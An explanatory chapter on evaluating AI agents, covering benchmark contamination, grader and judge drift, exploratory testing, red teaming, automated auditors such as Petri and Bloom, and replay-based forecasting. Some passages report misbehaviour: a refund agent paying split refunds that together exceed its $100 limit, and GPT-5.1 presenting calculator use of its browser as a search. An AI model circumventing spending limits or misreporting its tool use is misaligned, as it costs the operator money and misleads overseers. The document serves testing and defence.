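
A team can protect itself by keeping some tasks private or by regularly writing new ones.

Private tasks are cheaper, and because they stay the same, the team can compare scores over time. The shop could set aside 200 tasks that the people who write prompts never see. If the chosen prompt scores 86% on the usual suite and 80% on the private one, the usual score may be inflated. But the difference has a standard error of about 4 points, so a gap of 6 could be luck. Information about the private tasks also leaks into the agent whenever someone changes it because of a result, and the tasks go out of date as products and policies change. If the shop uses a hosted model, the provider receives the tasks too, so the contract should bar the provider from training on them.

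New tasks protect better against memorization and can cover what customers are asking for now. LiveBench, a public test set, regularly replaces its questions, and the shop could write tasks based on recent customer requests. But replacing tasks takes more work and makes scores harder to compare. When Recht and colleagues carefully repeated the original procedure for ImageNet, accuracy still fell by at least 11 points, apparently because the new images were a little harder. If the agent's score falls from 86% to 80% when the shop replaces its tasks, the team can't tell from those two numbers whether the agent got worse. It would have to run the old version of the agent on the new tasks too, or keep some tasks in both suites to link the scores.

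For most teams it makes sense to do some of each, using the rule from ease.ml/ci. Developers work freely with one set of tasks and run a private set only before a release. After a fixed number of releases, the private tasks join the development set and new ones replace them. The team has to choose that number by judgment, because the ease.ml/ci formula would require thousands of tasks. If the gap between the two scores widens, the team has reason to replace the private tasks sooner, since the development score is probably no longer a good guide to new requests.

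## When the graders and the standards change

A pass rate of 90% can mean different things in different years, even if the team has kept every task private and unchanged. The people who wrote the graders had certain answers in mind, and a new model may give good answers they didn't expect. People also change their minds about what a good answer is. An LLM judge may grade new kinds of output poorly, or its provider may replace it.

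### Good answers that the grader didn't expect

Anthropic describes a flight-booking task in τ2-bench, the successor to τ-bench, that Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" by helping the customer. The airline's policy didn't allow changes to basic economy flights, but it let passengers change cabin and let those in higher cabins change flights. The model found that it could upgrade the customer and then change the flight. The grader counted only a refusal as correct, so the model got no credit.

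Anthropic considers this a better solution for the user. The airline might disagree, since it presumably has a reason for selling cheap, inflexible tickets. The model's system card, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.5*, reports that the behavior stopped when the policy explicitly stated its intent to rule out every route to a change. So the original policy had left open whether the agent could use such a route, while the answer key assumed one answer. The score on a task like this means little until whoever runs the test decides what the agent should do.

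The faults in CORE-Bench were easier to settle. In this benchmark, an agent gets the code and data from a published scientific paper and has to reproduce its results. Opus 4.5 first scored 42%. Anthropic mentions grading faults and a restrictive harness, and *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a post by the benchmark's maintainers, shows how much each contributed. Switching from the maintainers' standard harness to Claude Code raised the score to 78%, and correcting the grading raised it to 95%.

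The harness even affected which model looked better. On the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard, Opus 4.5 scored 9 points below the older Opus 4.1 with the standard harness and 36 points above it with Claude Code. The benchmark has 45 tasks, so the 9-point gap could be due to chance, but the 36-point gap is much too large for that.

After the switch to Claude Code, Opus 4.5 still failed ten tasks, but only two of those failures were caused by the model's own mistakes. To allow for rounding and random variation, the maintainers had run each task three times by hand and accepted answers within a range based on those results. When all three runs gave the same number, the range had no width, so the grader rejected tiny rounding differences. Anthropic gives the example of a grader that expected 96.124991… and rejected 96.12. Other tasks had vague instructions that could reasonably be interpreted in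 more than one way. One task was impossible because the paper's dataset was no longer online.

When the maintainers created the benchmark, the best agents scored about 20%, so these faults were hard to spot among the many real failures. As an agent improves, unfair failures make up a growing share of its remaining failures. A faulty grader can also favor the wrong model. Anthropic reports that METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found tasks that told agents to reach a certain score but passed only those that exceeded it. As a result, models that followed the instructions scored lower than models that ignored them.

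Anthropic mainly advises reading transcripts, the full records of what the agent did, before believing a score. It also recommends grading the result instead of the steps, since agents often find valid approaches the test's designers didn't think of. However, scores aren't directly comparable when only one system's grades have been corrected. The leaderboard gives a manually corrected score, 95%, only for Opus 4.5, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's 62% came from the automatic grader.

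### Criteria that change during grading

Sometimes the grader applies the standard correctly, but people change the standard. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, named this "criteria drift" after watching nine professionals who had built software on language models. Each had up to 40 minutes to write checks for a program that picked out well-known people and other entities from tweets. They thought aloud as they looked through the program's outputs and marked some good or bad. A tool called EvalGen suggested criteria, turned them into checks (in code or as instructions to an LLM judge), and kept the checks that agreed best with each person's marks.

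Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. For example, two participants began by requiring every entity to be a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they decided it was enough if most entities were. Another participant noticed that some outputs kept hashtags while others wrote "Nike" for "#Nike", and had to decide whether that was acceptable. One person twice marked an output as bad just to be consistent with earlier marks.

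Shankar and colleagues call this a catch-22 because people need criteria to grade outputs, but need to grade outputs to find out what their criteria are. The researchers doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, because they partly depended on the model's outputs. The sessions were too short to test this, and most participants worked on a task the researchers had given them. People who grade their own product's outputs every week might settle on stable criteria, at least until the product changes.

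Criteria drift can be a form of learning, but the participants who settled for "most" may simply have lowered their standard to what the model could manage. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) ask whether such changes are overfitting. They studied five dietitians, five math teachers, ten people who had used dietitians' or tutors' services, and five language models. Each person wrote criteria for three requests in one of the two fields, and each model wrote criteria for the requests in both. The people and models first wrote criteria from the request alone, then again after reading three AI-generated answers.

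Some of the changes to the dietitians' criteria look like learning. One dietitian added a rule against recommending the paleo diet after an answer recommended it. Other changes reflected whatever the answers happened to contain. After one answer began by saying that a cereal was a poor choice, a dietitian added a criterion that answers should give the verdict right away. The dietitians wrote no criteria about whether answers were easy to understand before reading any, and an average of 4.2 each afterward. The language models mostly wrote criteria about what was already in the answers, not what was missing.

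The study can't show how much of this was overfitting, because everyone in a field read the same answers. A better test would be to show two groups of experts different answers and check whether their criteria diverged. Until someone runs that test, it seems sensible to have experts write criteria before they see any outputs, as Szymanski and colleagues recommend. When someone later proposes changing the criteria, the team can ask whether it would still want that change if the model had behaved differently.

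### Writing rubrics from different attempts

*RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) automates part of this process. It improves a rubric, a written list of grading criteria, by comparing several attempts at the same task. Suppose a user asks for a column of totals in a spreadsheet. One agent enters formulas and another pastes in the correct numbers. Both would pass a rubric that checks only the totals, but the pasted numbers won't update when someone edits the sheet. Comparing the two attempts shows that the rubric is missing a criterion.

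RubricCraft grades every attempt against every criterion and cites evidence for each verdict. It then looks for differences that no criterion covers, criteria that fail good work, and criteria too vague to apply consistently. It edits the rubric and checks the new version on the same attempts or new ones.

Hasanbeig and colleagues tested the rubrics on 259 spreadsheet tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 had attempted. RubricCraft's rubrics passed 29.5% of the wrong outputs and didn't fail any of the 190 outputs that the benchmark's own checker had passed. Rubrics that the same model wrote without seeing any solutions passed 42.6% of the wrong outputs. RubricCraft's first drafts did about as well as its final versions, so the gain came from how the system drafted the rubrics, with help from the benchmark's reference solutions, and not from repairing them later.

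Repairs based on attempts from all three models had mixed results. AI reviewers judged 11 of the 19 they examined to be improvements and four to be harmful. They also concluded that the benchmark's reference solution was wrong on 11 of the 19 tasks, so disagreement with a rubric can be a useful sign that the answer key may be wrong. Some of the harmful repairs show the danger of fitting standards to outputs, because they accepted a mistake that all three models had made.

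### Standards that rise

People's standards can also become stricter as AI improves. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied 1.26 million votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models. Voters can choose one answer, call it a tie, or say that both are bad. The study included only fixed model versions.

From May 2023 to August 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes for the same pair of models rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. It rose for all 14 pairs that people had judged often in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. Repeat voters became stricter too, so new voters weren't the only cause. But in 2024 the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner stayed flat, so people still agreed about which answer was better but were less willing to call either one acceptable.

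The public data don't include the text of the questions, so harder questions may explain some of the rise. But the rise also appeared on easy questions in English. If the shop's graders became stricter at the same rate, their approval of an unchanged support agent would fall by about 20 points in a year.

The shop can measure this by mixing some old conversations into each new batch without telling the graders which are which. If approval of the old conversations falls, the graders have become stricter. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) uses this method, with the same control ideas included in two rounds of rating AI-generated research ideas. On Chatbot Arena, models' results trended upward by an average of 1.40 points a month. Correcting each model's results for the shift on other models' pairs reduced that trend to 0.19 points a month.

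### How a judge's mistakes change the score

Suppose the shop's LLM judge wrongly passes 5% of bad conversations and wrongly fails 10% of good ones. If a share q of the conversations are good, the measured pass rate is

0.90 × q + 0.05 × (1 − q)

When 80% of conversations are good, the judge's score is 73%. When 90% are good, it is 81.5%. Both scores are too low, and a real gain of 10 points appears as 8.5. The shop could tolerate these errors because a better agent still gets a higher score.

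Now suppose the provider replaces the judge with a more lenient model, which wrongly passes 20% of bad conversations and wrongly fails only 2% of good ones. If 80% of conversations are still good, the new score is

0.98 × 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 82.4%

The agent appears to have improved by 9.4 points, although it hasn't changed. The new judge can also hide a decline. If the agent gets worse and only 75% of conversations are good, the score is 78.5%, which still looks like an improvement over 73%.

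Real changes to the judge can have effects this large. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge of two fixed sets of outputs, and average scores for some qualities rose by as much as 7 points out of 100. Giving the original judge a stricter prompt lowered some averages by as much as 23 points.

### A fixed judge and new kinds of output

A judge can also become less accurate without changing, because the outputs it grades have changed. *PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026) calls this judge drift, meaning that a fixed judge agrees less with the human standard as new cases arrive. The paper's system, also called PromptOps, keeps revising the judge's prompt to restore agreement.

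PromptOps can revise the judge's prompt on a schedule or when the judge's recent errors become too large. For example, it can start a revision when the gap between the judge's scores and human scores averages at least 0.4 points on a five-point scale over the last 20 cases. It normally writes new prompts using the cases since the last revision and chooses among them using an earlier batch. In one of the five methods tested, a stronger model writes 12 new rubrics, six from scratch and six by editing the current one. PromptOps then compares these with the current rubric and keeps the one that performs best.

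The researchers tested this on streams of 500 turns from online-shopping conversations, in which the mix of human scores changed abruptly after turn 214. With a GPT-5.4 nano judge and one version of the rubric method, the typical error in one type of stream was 0.37 before the change, 58% lower than with the original prompt. Just after the change it rose to 0.66, 12% higher than with the original prompt, probably because the revised rubric had become too specialized. By the end the error had fallen to 0.52, 25% lower than with the original prompt.

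All 12 tested combinations of judge and revision method ended up better than the original prompt, but most didn't fully regain their earlier advantage. Faster reactions helped. The rubric method's error over the whole stream was 0.47 with the 20-case trigger and 0.53 on a schedule.

These experiments immediately supplied a human score for every turn. A team with that much human grading wouldn't need an LLM judge, and Kleinkop and colleagues acknowledge that real feedback is slower, sparser and less reliable. Revising the judge also makes its scores harder to compare over time, because one scheduled run can use up to seven different prompts.

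### Regrading stored outputs

The way to keep scores comparable is to store the agent's outputs and grade them again whenever the judge or rubric changes. In the shop's example, the old agent handles 80% of conversations well and the new one handles 75% well. If both judges grade both sets of stored conversations, the pass rates are:

| | Old judge | New judge |
|---|---|---|
| Old agent's conversations | 73.0% | 82.4% |
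| New agent's conversations | 68.8% | 78.5% |

Each judge gives the new agent a lower score than the old one. A team that compared only the old agent's original score with the new agent's latest score would see a rise from 73.0% to 78.5%. If the provider has already retired the old judge, the team can still compare the two agents using the new judge's scores.

The table doesn't show which judge is more accurate. To find out, people need to grade a sample of the conversations, preferably including some the judges disagree on. A second LLM judge isn't enough. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns that both may share a weakness, such as preferring fluent answers to accurate ones.

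Human labels from a random sample also let the team correct the score:

true share good = (measured pass rate − share of bad outputs passed) ÷ (1 − share of bad outputs passed − share of good outputs failed)

For the old judge, this gives (0.73 − 0.05) ÷ 0.85 = 80%. The correction is only as accurate as the estimated error rates. If people have labeled 200 good conversations and 50 bad ones, uncertainty about those rates alone gives the result a standard error of about 2 points.

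A hosted judge can change without notice, so the team also needs to check it between planned updates. Li's method keeps 200 outputs with fixed human labels and has the current judge rescore one of them for every five new outputs. Since these outputs and labels never change, a lasting shift in the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels must come from the judge.

To detect a shift, the software places imaginary bets that the gap has changed. If the judge scores five qualities, there are ten bets, because each gap can move up or down. When nothing has changed, each bet has at most a 1% chance of ever growing to 100 times its starting value. The software raises an alarm when any bet reaches that level, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 10%, however long the team keeps watching. By contrast, Li repeated an ordinary 5% significance test after every new score and got false alarms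 in 75% of simulated runs on one dataset.

Li's method detected the switch to Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on the other, typically after about 500 outputs. With only 50 labeled outputs and one rescored for every 20 new outputs, it detected the switch in 4 of 60 runs on each dataset. If the product and the judge get worse together, the method by design reports only the change in the judge, so the team has to check the product again afterward.

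In the kind of judge drift that PromptOps addresses, the judge fails on new kinds of output, so old outputs can't reveal it. The shop therefore needs people to grade a fresh sample of recent conversations from time to time, with a few old ones mixed in to check the people's grading.

The team should give each rubric a version number and save it with every score, along with the judge's model and prompt, the full conversation and the final state of the order database. If the shop later decides that the agent must always mention the return deadline, the team can also apply the new rubric to last year's conversations. If a new criterion depends on something the team didn't save, such as how long each reply took, it would have to run the old agent again, if the old model is still available.

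## Exploratory testing

Consistent judges and rubrics let a team trust its scores on the situations in its suite, but the team learns nothing about situations outside it. In exploratory testing, a person chooses each probe after seeing what the system did with the last one. This is a good way to find faults nobody has listed, and the team can then write tests for them.

### Learning, designing and testing at once

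James Bach's *History of Definitions of ET* (2015) traces the term "exploratory testing" to Cem Kaner's 1988 book *Testing Computer Software*, which described such tests as "whatever comes to mind" and "guerrilla raids". Bach and Kaner are software testers who later popularized the practice together. According to *Exploratory Testing*, a page by Bach's consulting company, Satisfice, Kaner took the word "exploratory" from the statistician John Tukey's term "exploratory data analysis". Testers had previously called the practice "ad hoc testing", which made it sound careless.

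In *Exploratory Testing Explained* (2003), Bach defines exploratory testing as "simultaneous learning, test design, and test execution". In scripted testing, someone first studies the product and writes down inputs and expected results, and a person or program runs the tests later. An exploratory tester does all three at once, so any result can change the next test.

Bach gives the example of checking whether a photo editor was stable enough for a Microsoft certification. While going through the menus, Bach found a setting for how much memory the program could use, turned it down to 5%, made an enormous image and applied a "ripple" effect. The program wouldn't apply it because it didn't have enough memory. This was sensible, and it gave Bach a standard for judging the other effects. The others that Bach tried ran for five minutes and then crashed the program. Bach then turned the memory setting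 all the way up, and the operating system froze. This took about 30 minutes, and no written test had mentioned the memory setting.

Like Beizer with the pesticide paradox, Bach argues that a repeated test is less likely to find a problem than a new one. This argument is weaker for an AI agent, because its model and prompt may have changed since the last run. Bach recommends a mix of scripted and exploratory testing for most situations.

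### Sessions, charters and notes

Exploratory testing is hard to manage because a tester who spends a day following hunches may not be able to explain afterward what they tested. In *Session-Based Test Management*, Jonathan Bach (2000) describes a solution he and his brother James developed for a demanding client. They divided the work into uninterrupted sessions of about 90 minutes, each with a charter, a sentence or two describing what to test or what problems to look for.

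The tester filled in a session sheet with notes, bugs, and "issues", which were questions about the product or the testing. For example, one charter was to analyze the View menu in a map program. The tester found that zooming in made the program prompt for the second CD even when that CD was already in the drive. Under issues, the tester asked which details the map was supposed to show at each zoom level.

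The sheet also recorded how much of the session the tester spent testing, investigating bugs and setting up, and how much followed the charter. Testers could leave the charter if they came across something important. Afterward, the test manager went through the sheet with the tester in a short debriefing. When the team tried skipping the debriefings, the sheets got worse and the numbers became meaningless.

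### A session with the refund agent

Suppose a tester at the shop gets the charter "Explore returns of orders with several items, and look for refunds the policy doesn't allow." The agent may refund up to $100 by itself and must refer anything larger to a person. The suite already tests one request below the limit and one above it, and the agent passes both tests.

The tester creates an order for a water bottle at $54.04 and a pet bed at $78.50 and asks to return both. The agent correctly declines the $132.54 refund, explaining that it can only handle refunds up to $100. In response, the tester tries a smaller request and asks to return just the bottle. The agent correctly refunds $54.04.

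The bed alone is also below the limit, so the tester asks to return it next. The agent refunds $78.50, which means it has now paid out in total the $132.54 it refused a few minutes earlier.

One failure could be a fluke, so the tester repeats the conversation with five new orders, and the agent pays both refunds in four of them. To check whether the agent has lost track of the first refund, the tester asks for the second one in a new conversation. The log shows that the agent looked up the order, found the earlier refund and paid anyway. The tester then orders a single item for $180 and asks for two refunds of $90. The agent refuses in all five attempts, so the fault seems to affect only separate items.

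The tester reports the bug and adds a separate issue about the written policy, which doesn't specify whether the limit applies to each request or to the whole order. Someone at the shop has to decide that before anyone can write a fair test.

### Experiments with a text editor

Three related experiments compared exploratory and scripted testing on jEdit, a text editor to which researchers had added bugs. *Defect Detection Efficiency* (Itkonen, Mäntylä and Lassenius, 2007) reports the first, with 79 software engineering students. Each student explored one set of features and tested another from a script, in two 90-minute sessions. The students had written their own scripts beforehand, which took about seven hours on average. *Are Test Cases Needed?* (Itkonen and Mäntylä, 2013) reports a repeat of the experiment with 51 students, fewer features and no time limit.

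Afzal, Ghazi and colleagues (2014) recruited 46 students and 24 people from industry for *An experiment on the effectiveness and efficiency of exploratory testing*. Half did exploratory testing for 90 minutes, while the other half had to write and run test scripts in the same time.

| Experiment | Time exploring | Time scripting and testing | Defects per explorer | Defects per scripted tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
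| Itkonen and colleagues | 1.5 hours | About 8.5 hours | 7.04 | 6.37 |
| Itkonen and Mäntylä | 4.6 hours | 19.5 hours | 5.47 | 6.06 |
| Afzal and colleagues | 1.5 hours | 1.5 hours | 8.34 | 1.83 |

The first two differences could be due to chance (p-values of 0.088 and 0.093), and they point in opposite directions. The third is far too large to be due to chance. The results probably differ mainly because the researchers counted the time for writing scripts differently. The two methods found about the same number of defects when this time was not counted, but scripted testers who had to write their scripts within the 90 minutes had much less time left to test. Together the experiments suggest that a script doesn't make a tester much better or worse at finding defects the first time, but takes many hours to write.

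Exploration had some other advantages. In the experiment by Afzal and colleagues, 35% of the defects that explorers found required a combination of two or more inputs, compared with 21% of those that scripted testers found. Scripted testers in the first two experiments also filed significantly more false reports, such as duplicates and descriptions of bugs that didn't exist.

The use of students matters less than you might expect, because exploration had a large advantage among both students and industry testers in the third experiment. Explorers from industry found a median of nine defects, compared with 2.5 for scripted testers from industry. Among students, the medians were six for explorers and one for scripted testers.

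The differences between a text editor and an AI agent matter more. The text editor's testers could look up the correct behavior in a user's guide, and most bugs presumably appeared every time someone repeated the same steps. A person testing the refund agent often has to decide what correct behavior is, and has to repeat the steps that led to a failure to find out how often it happens. The experiments also measured only the first round of testing, which was done by hand. A script for an AI agent usually runs automatically, perhaps every night for a year, so the work of writing it is spread over hundreds of runs. The experiments therefore support exploring a new feature before writing many tests for it, but they don't show how a team should divide its time over a year.

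### Spot checks, red teams and transcripts

At OpenAI, experienced model designers spend significant time talking to each new model before release. They know the company's guidelines well, but also rely on taste. In 2025, OpenAI overruled these testers' doubts about GPT-4o. A charter and a few saved conversations would give whoever makes the decision evidence beyond the testers' feelings, and would let other testers try to reproduce what they found.

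In red teaming, testers act as adversaries and try to make the system do harm. OpenAI has both staff and outsiders do this when it releases a frontier model or a risky new product feature. The testers check the model's defenses against known harms and look for new harms. A red team at the shop would pose as fraudsters and might well discover the split refund. It would be less likely to notice the agent giving honest customers the wrong return deadline, since that doesn't help a fraudster.

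A team can also explore by reading transcripts of past conversations. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* points out that many failures are visible only in the record of an agent's steps, and that one early mistake can cause a series of later ones. The reader of a transcript should therefore look for the first mistake. For example, an agent that opens the wrong order may then quote the wrong price, calculate the wrong refund and apologize for a delay that never happened.

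After reading a few dozen transcripts, the team can sort its notes into types of failure and count them. If 11 of 30 failures began with the wrong order, the team should probably fix that first. It's better to choose the types after reading, because a list written beforehand will mostly contain failures the team already expected.

A random sample of transcripts can miss a rare failure. A failure that occurs in 2% of conversations has a 36% chance of not appearing in 50 transcripts, and a 5% chance of not appearing in 150. Readers can also overlook a failure that does appear, especially in a long transcript. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* notes that a long task can produce more than 100,000 tokens, most of them irrelevant to any given failure.

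### Using a model to explore

Anthropic automated some of this work because models can behave in far more ways than researchers can test by hand. Marco Tulio Ribeiro and Scott Lundberg published an early system of this kind, AdaTest, in 2022. A person supplied a few example tests on a topic, such as sentences expressing negative opinions that a program should label as negative. A language model wrote many similar sentences, and the software ran them through the program and listed the most likely failures first. The person kept the real failures, and the language model used them as examples for the next round. The tests therefore moved toward areas where the program was weak, while a person still judged every result. Ribeiro and Lundberg found that people were five to ten times as effective at finding bugs with AdaTest as with existing methods.

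Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, automates whole conversations. An auditor model talks to the target, which is the model under test, and a judge model scores the transcript. A person supplies a "seed", which is a scenario or an instruction about what to investigate. For the shop, the seed might be "Find out whether the agent can be talked into refunding more than $100."

The auditor then plays the customer and adapts to the target's replies. It can also write the target's system prompt and invent tools, according to *Petri*, an unofficial summary of the release. If an approach fails, the auditor can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. For example, it might plead with the refund agent, get a refusal, go back to the first message and ask for refunds one item at a time. The judge then scores each transcript for problems, and people can read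 the worst ones.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 new scenarios and measures that make it harder for the target model to notice that it is being tested. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, reports that Petri 3.0 came out in May, when Anthropic transferred the project to an independent nonprofit. Anthropic had used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. The new version has an add-on called Dish, which Anthropic says can run tests with the model's real system prompt and surrounding software. This is especially useful to a company testing a product, because it wants to know how its own agent behaves and not just the model inside it.

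Petri 3.0 also works with Bloom, another Anthropic tool. Petri looks for many kinds of problem, while Bloom measures one chosen behavior in more depth. Anthropic describes how it works in four stages:

1. Understanding: a model studies the person's description of the behavior, along with any example transcripts.
2. Ideation: a model writes scenarios that might produce the behavior, each with a situation, a simulated user, a system prompt and an environment.
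3. Rollout: a model plays the user and simulates the tools' responses while the target works through each scenario.
4. Judgment: a judge scores every transcript for the behavior, and another model analyzes the results as a whole.

Bloom's main result is the elicitation rate, which Anthropic defines as the share of conversations in which the behavior's score exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is 7 out of 10 and 18 of 100 conversations score above it, the rate is 18%. Bloom designs its scenarios to provoke the behavior, so this rate doesn't mean that the agent would misbehave with 18% of customers. The rate also depends on the auditor, since a more persuasive auditor may get a higher rate from an unchanged target.

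### What exploration can miss

When a tester finds no problems, the product may be good, or the tester may have looked in the wrong places. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* says there is no widely accepted way to measure whether a set of agent tests covers enough.

Having two people explore the same charter separately gives a rough idea. Suppose one finds 12 faults, the other finds 10, and six are the same. The second tester found half of the first tester's faults. If that tester also found half of all the faults, there are 20 in total:

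12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20

Together the testers have found 16 faults, so about four remain. Ecologists estimate fish populations the same way, by marking some fish and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. The estimate is usually too low for software, because both testers tend to find the obvious faults and miss the obscure ones.

Results also depend heavily on who does the testing. In Itkonen and Mäntylä's experiment, the students together found 40 different defects by exploring. Each student explored only about half of the features and so could have found roughly 20 of those defects, but the average student found five or six. Afzal and colleagues cite a 2004 review that found that combining the work of several testers reveals more defects than combining techniques. So two 90-minute sessions by different people will probably reveal more defects than one three-hour session.

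These differences between people make it hard to compare sessions over time. If testers found eight faults last month and three this month, the agent may have improved, or a better tester may have been away. Jonathan Bach warns that a persuasive tester or a biased manager can also distort the session records. The shop shouldn't use faults per session to measure quality. It can use the sessions to find faults and its fixed suite to measure progress in fixing them.

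An auditing model is easier to keep constant, and it can run thousands of conversations. But the auditor may have the same blind spots as its target, particularly if both come from the same company, and running more conversations with the same auditor won't fix this. If both treat the $100 limit as applying to each request, the auditor may never try splitting a refund, and a judge that interprets the limit the same way would approve the result. Hasanbeig and colleagues found a similar problem with rubrics, when automatic repairs accepted a mistake that all three of their test models had made.

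Petri 3.0 lets a team change the auditor without changing the target, for example to try one from another company. The team can also plant known faults, as the researchers did in jEdit, and count how many the auditor finds. If the auditor misses half of them, a clean report is weak evidence that the target has no faults. Even a perfect result only covers the kinds of fault that somebody thought to plant, so it's still worth having people explore.

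### Turning a finding into a test

Many findings from exploratory testing never become tests. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* says developers often inspect an agent's steps while debugging but rarely turn what they check into automated tests. Di Martino (2023) notes that research on exploratory testing has mostly measured how many bugs people find and has focused less on producing tests that a team can rerun.

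The team can add the conversation about the bottle and the bed to the suite, but it needs to run the test several times. The unfixed agent paid both refunds in four of five attempts, so it would pass a single run about one time in five by luck.

A bigger problem is that one conversation covers only a small part of the fault. Suppose an engineer adds a line to the prompt telling the agent to count earlier refunds in the same conversation. The agent now passes the saved test every time, but a customer can still get around the limit by closing the chat and opening a new one. If the team had written 20 variations, 12 within one conversation and eight across two, the eight would still fail and the engineer would know the fix was incomplete.

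The tester's notes are a good source for these variations because they record which changes made the fault appear or disappear. Here the team should vary the items, the prices, the order of the requests and the time between them. It should also include customers who return two items worth $80 in total, since an agent that always refused a second refund would pass the other tests. The team should withhold a few variations from whoever writes the fix.

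Anthropic recommends two checks on any new task. Two experts working separately should agree on whether an output passes, and here they couldn't agree until the shop decided what the limit applies to. The team should also have a reference solution, a known good result that passes all the graders, to prove the task is possible.

Once the shop decides that the limit covers the whole order, it can add a check to its graders that runs after every test. The check adds up the refunds on each order and fails the agent if they exceed $100 without a person's approval. It can catch the fault even in tests written for other purposes, such as those about damaged goods or late deliveries. The shop can also enforce the limit in its refund software, so that unapproved refunds over the limit fail whatever the agent decides, and test that software with exact amounts as it would any other program.

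## Testing on live traffic

Customers make requests that neither a human tester nor an auditing model would think of. A team can use those requests to test a new version before, during and after its release.

In a replay, the shop has the new version of its agent answer last week's conversations. In a shadow run, the new version also answers each request as it arrives, but customers see only the old version's answers. In a staged rollout, the team gives the new version to a small share of customers and widens the release if the measurements stay good. In an A/B test, the team randomly splits customers between two versions and compares the results.

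| Method | What goes in | What the team measures | Who bears the cost of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Stored requests | Graders' scores for the new answers | The team |
| Shadow run | Copies of current requests | Graders' scores, speed and software errors | The team |
| Staged rollout | Requests from a few customers | Failures and complaints | Those few customers |
| A/B test | Requests from two random groups | Differences in outcomes and behavior | The group with the worse version |

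A shadow run roughly doubles the computing bill, but it shows how the new version handles busy periods and today's orders. The shop has to disconnect the shadow agent from its refund software, or both versions will refund a customer who returns a $54.04 bottle.

### Forecasting failures from old conversations

OpenAI has long used live conversations to build difficult tests. Its Production Benchmarks concentrate on cases that existing models handled badly, so OpenAI warns that error rates on these benchmarks don't represent ordinary traffic.

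In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tried to forecast how often a new model would misbehave with ordinary users. They took a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a message from the user, and had the new model write the next answer. A grader model checked these answers for 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as lying about using a tool. After release, the same grader checked the new model's real conversations. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5 models.

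The typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). If the true rate was 10 in 100,000, the typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7 in 100,000.

Williams and colleagues also compared replays with the difficult prompts from the Production Benchmarks. In 13 cases, the rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models. The replays correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them. The difficult prompts did so in seven, about as good as guessing. With only 13 cases, the gap could be luck, but a model could plausibly improve on the hardest requests while getting worse on ordinary ones.

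A forecast that nothing would change was harder to beat. For GPT-5.4, the replays were more accurate than that forecast in 11 of 20 categories but no better on average. They were more accurate in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. But a forecast of no change is bound to do badly in those categories, and nobody knows beforehand which ones they will be.

Replays can also reveal misbehavior that nobody has listed. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. Williams and colleagues found that an automated audit of replayed conversations would have exposed this behavior before release. This single example, a fairly common fault found in hindsight, is weak evidence of how many faults an audit would miss.

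Models don't seem to recognize replays as tests, either. The researchers had GPT-5.2 sort conversations into tests and real use. It labeled 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and at least 98.9% of those from conventional test sets.

### Where a replay differs from real use

The customers in a replay can't react to the new version. If the old agent asked for an order number and the new one asks for a photo of the damage, the customer's recorded reply makes no sense. Williams and colleagues therefore stopped after one answer. In their early experiments, simulating more turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts, but a support agent can have faults that develop over several turns. An agent that concedes a little more with each reply may seem strict in a replay, because the earlier replies came from the stricter old version. Shadow runs have the same weakness,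 since the customer is talking to the old agent.

The largest errors came mostly from differences between the test setup and the live system. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for the calculator trick. The replay predicted it in 1.7 answers per 100,000, but the live rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. The researchers looked for the cause of the errors by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4, so that any large difference from the live rate had to come from the test setup. They concluded that with a perfect copy of the live system, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the replayed answers and the software in the live product, which they have since corrected.

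Tool use is harder to replay because the results depend on files, websites and other things outside the conversation. Coding agents are especially difficult because one session can involve hundreds of tool calls. Letting an unreleased agent act on live systems could also cause the damage that the test is meant to prevent. The researchers had another model simulate the tools for about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's employees. At first, a judge model mistook the simulated session for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about what a judge would get by guessing, when the researchers let the simulator consult the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only network services.

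The shop has an easier job because it can restore a copy of its order database from the day of each conversation and let the agent issue refunds in that copy.

Privacy limits what a team can replay. OpenAI used only conversations from people who let it use their data to improve its models. It removed identifying details and left out business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with file attachments, so the forecasts may be less accurate for those uses. Keeping conversations is also a risk, and *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* lists keeping logs past their authorized retention period as a privacy failure to guard against. If the shop deletes chats after 90 days, it can't replay last December's gift returns in October.

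A team without usable logs can start from public conversations. Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to publication. Forecasts based on it were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations.

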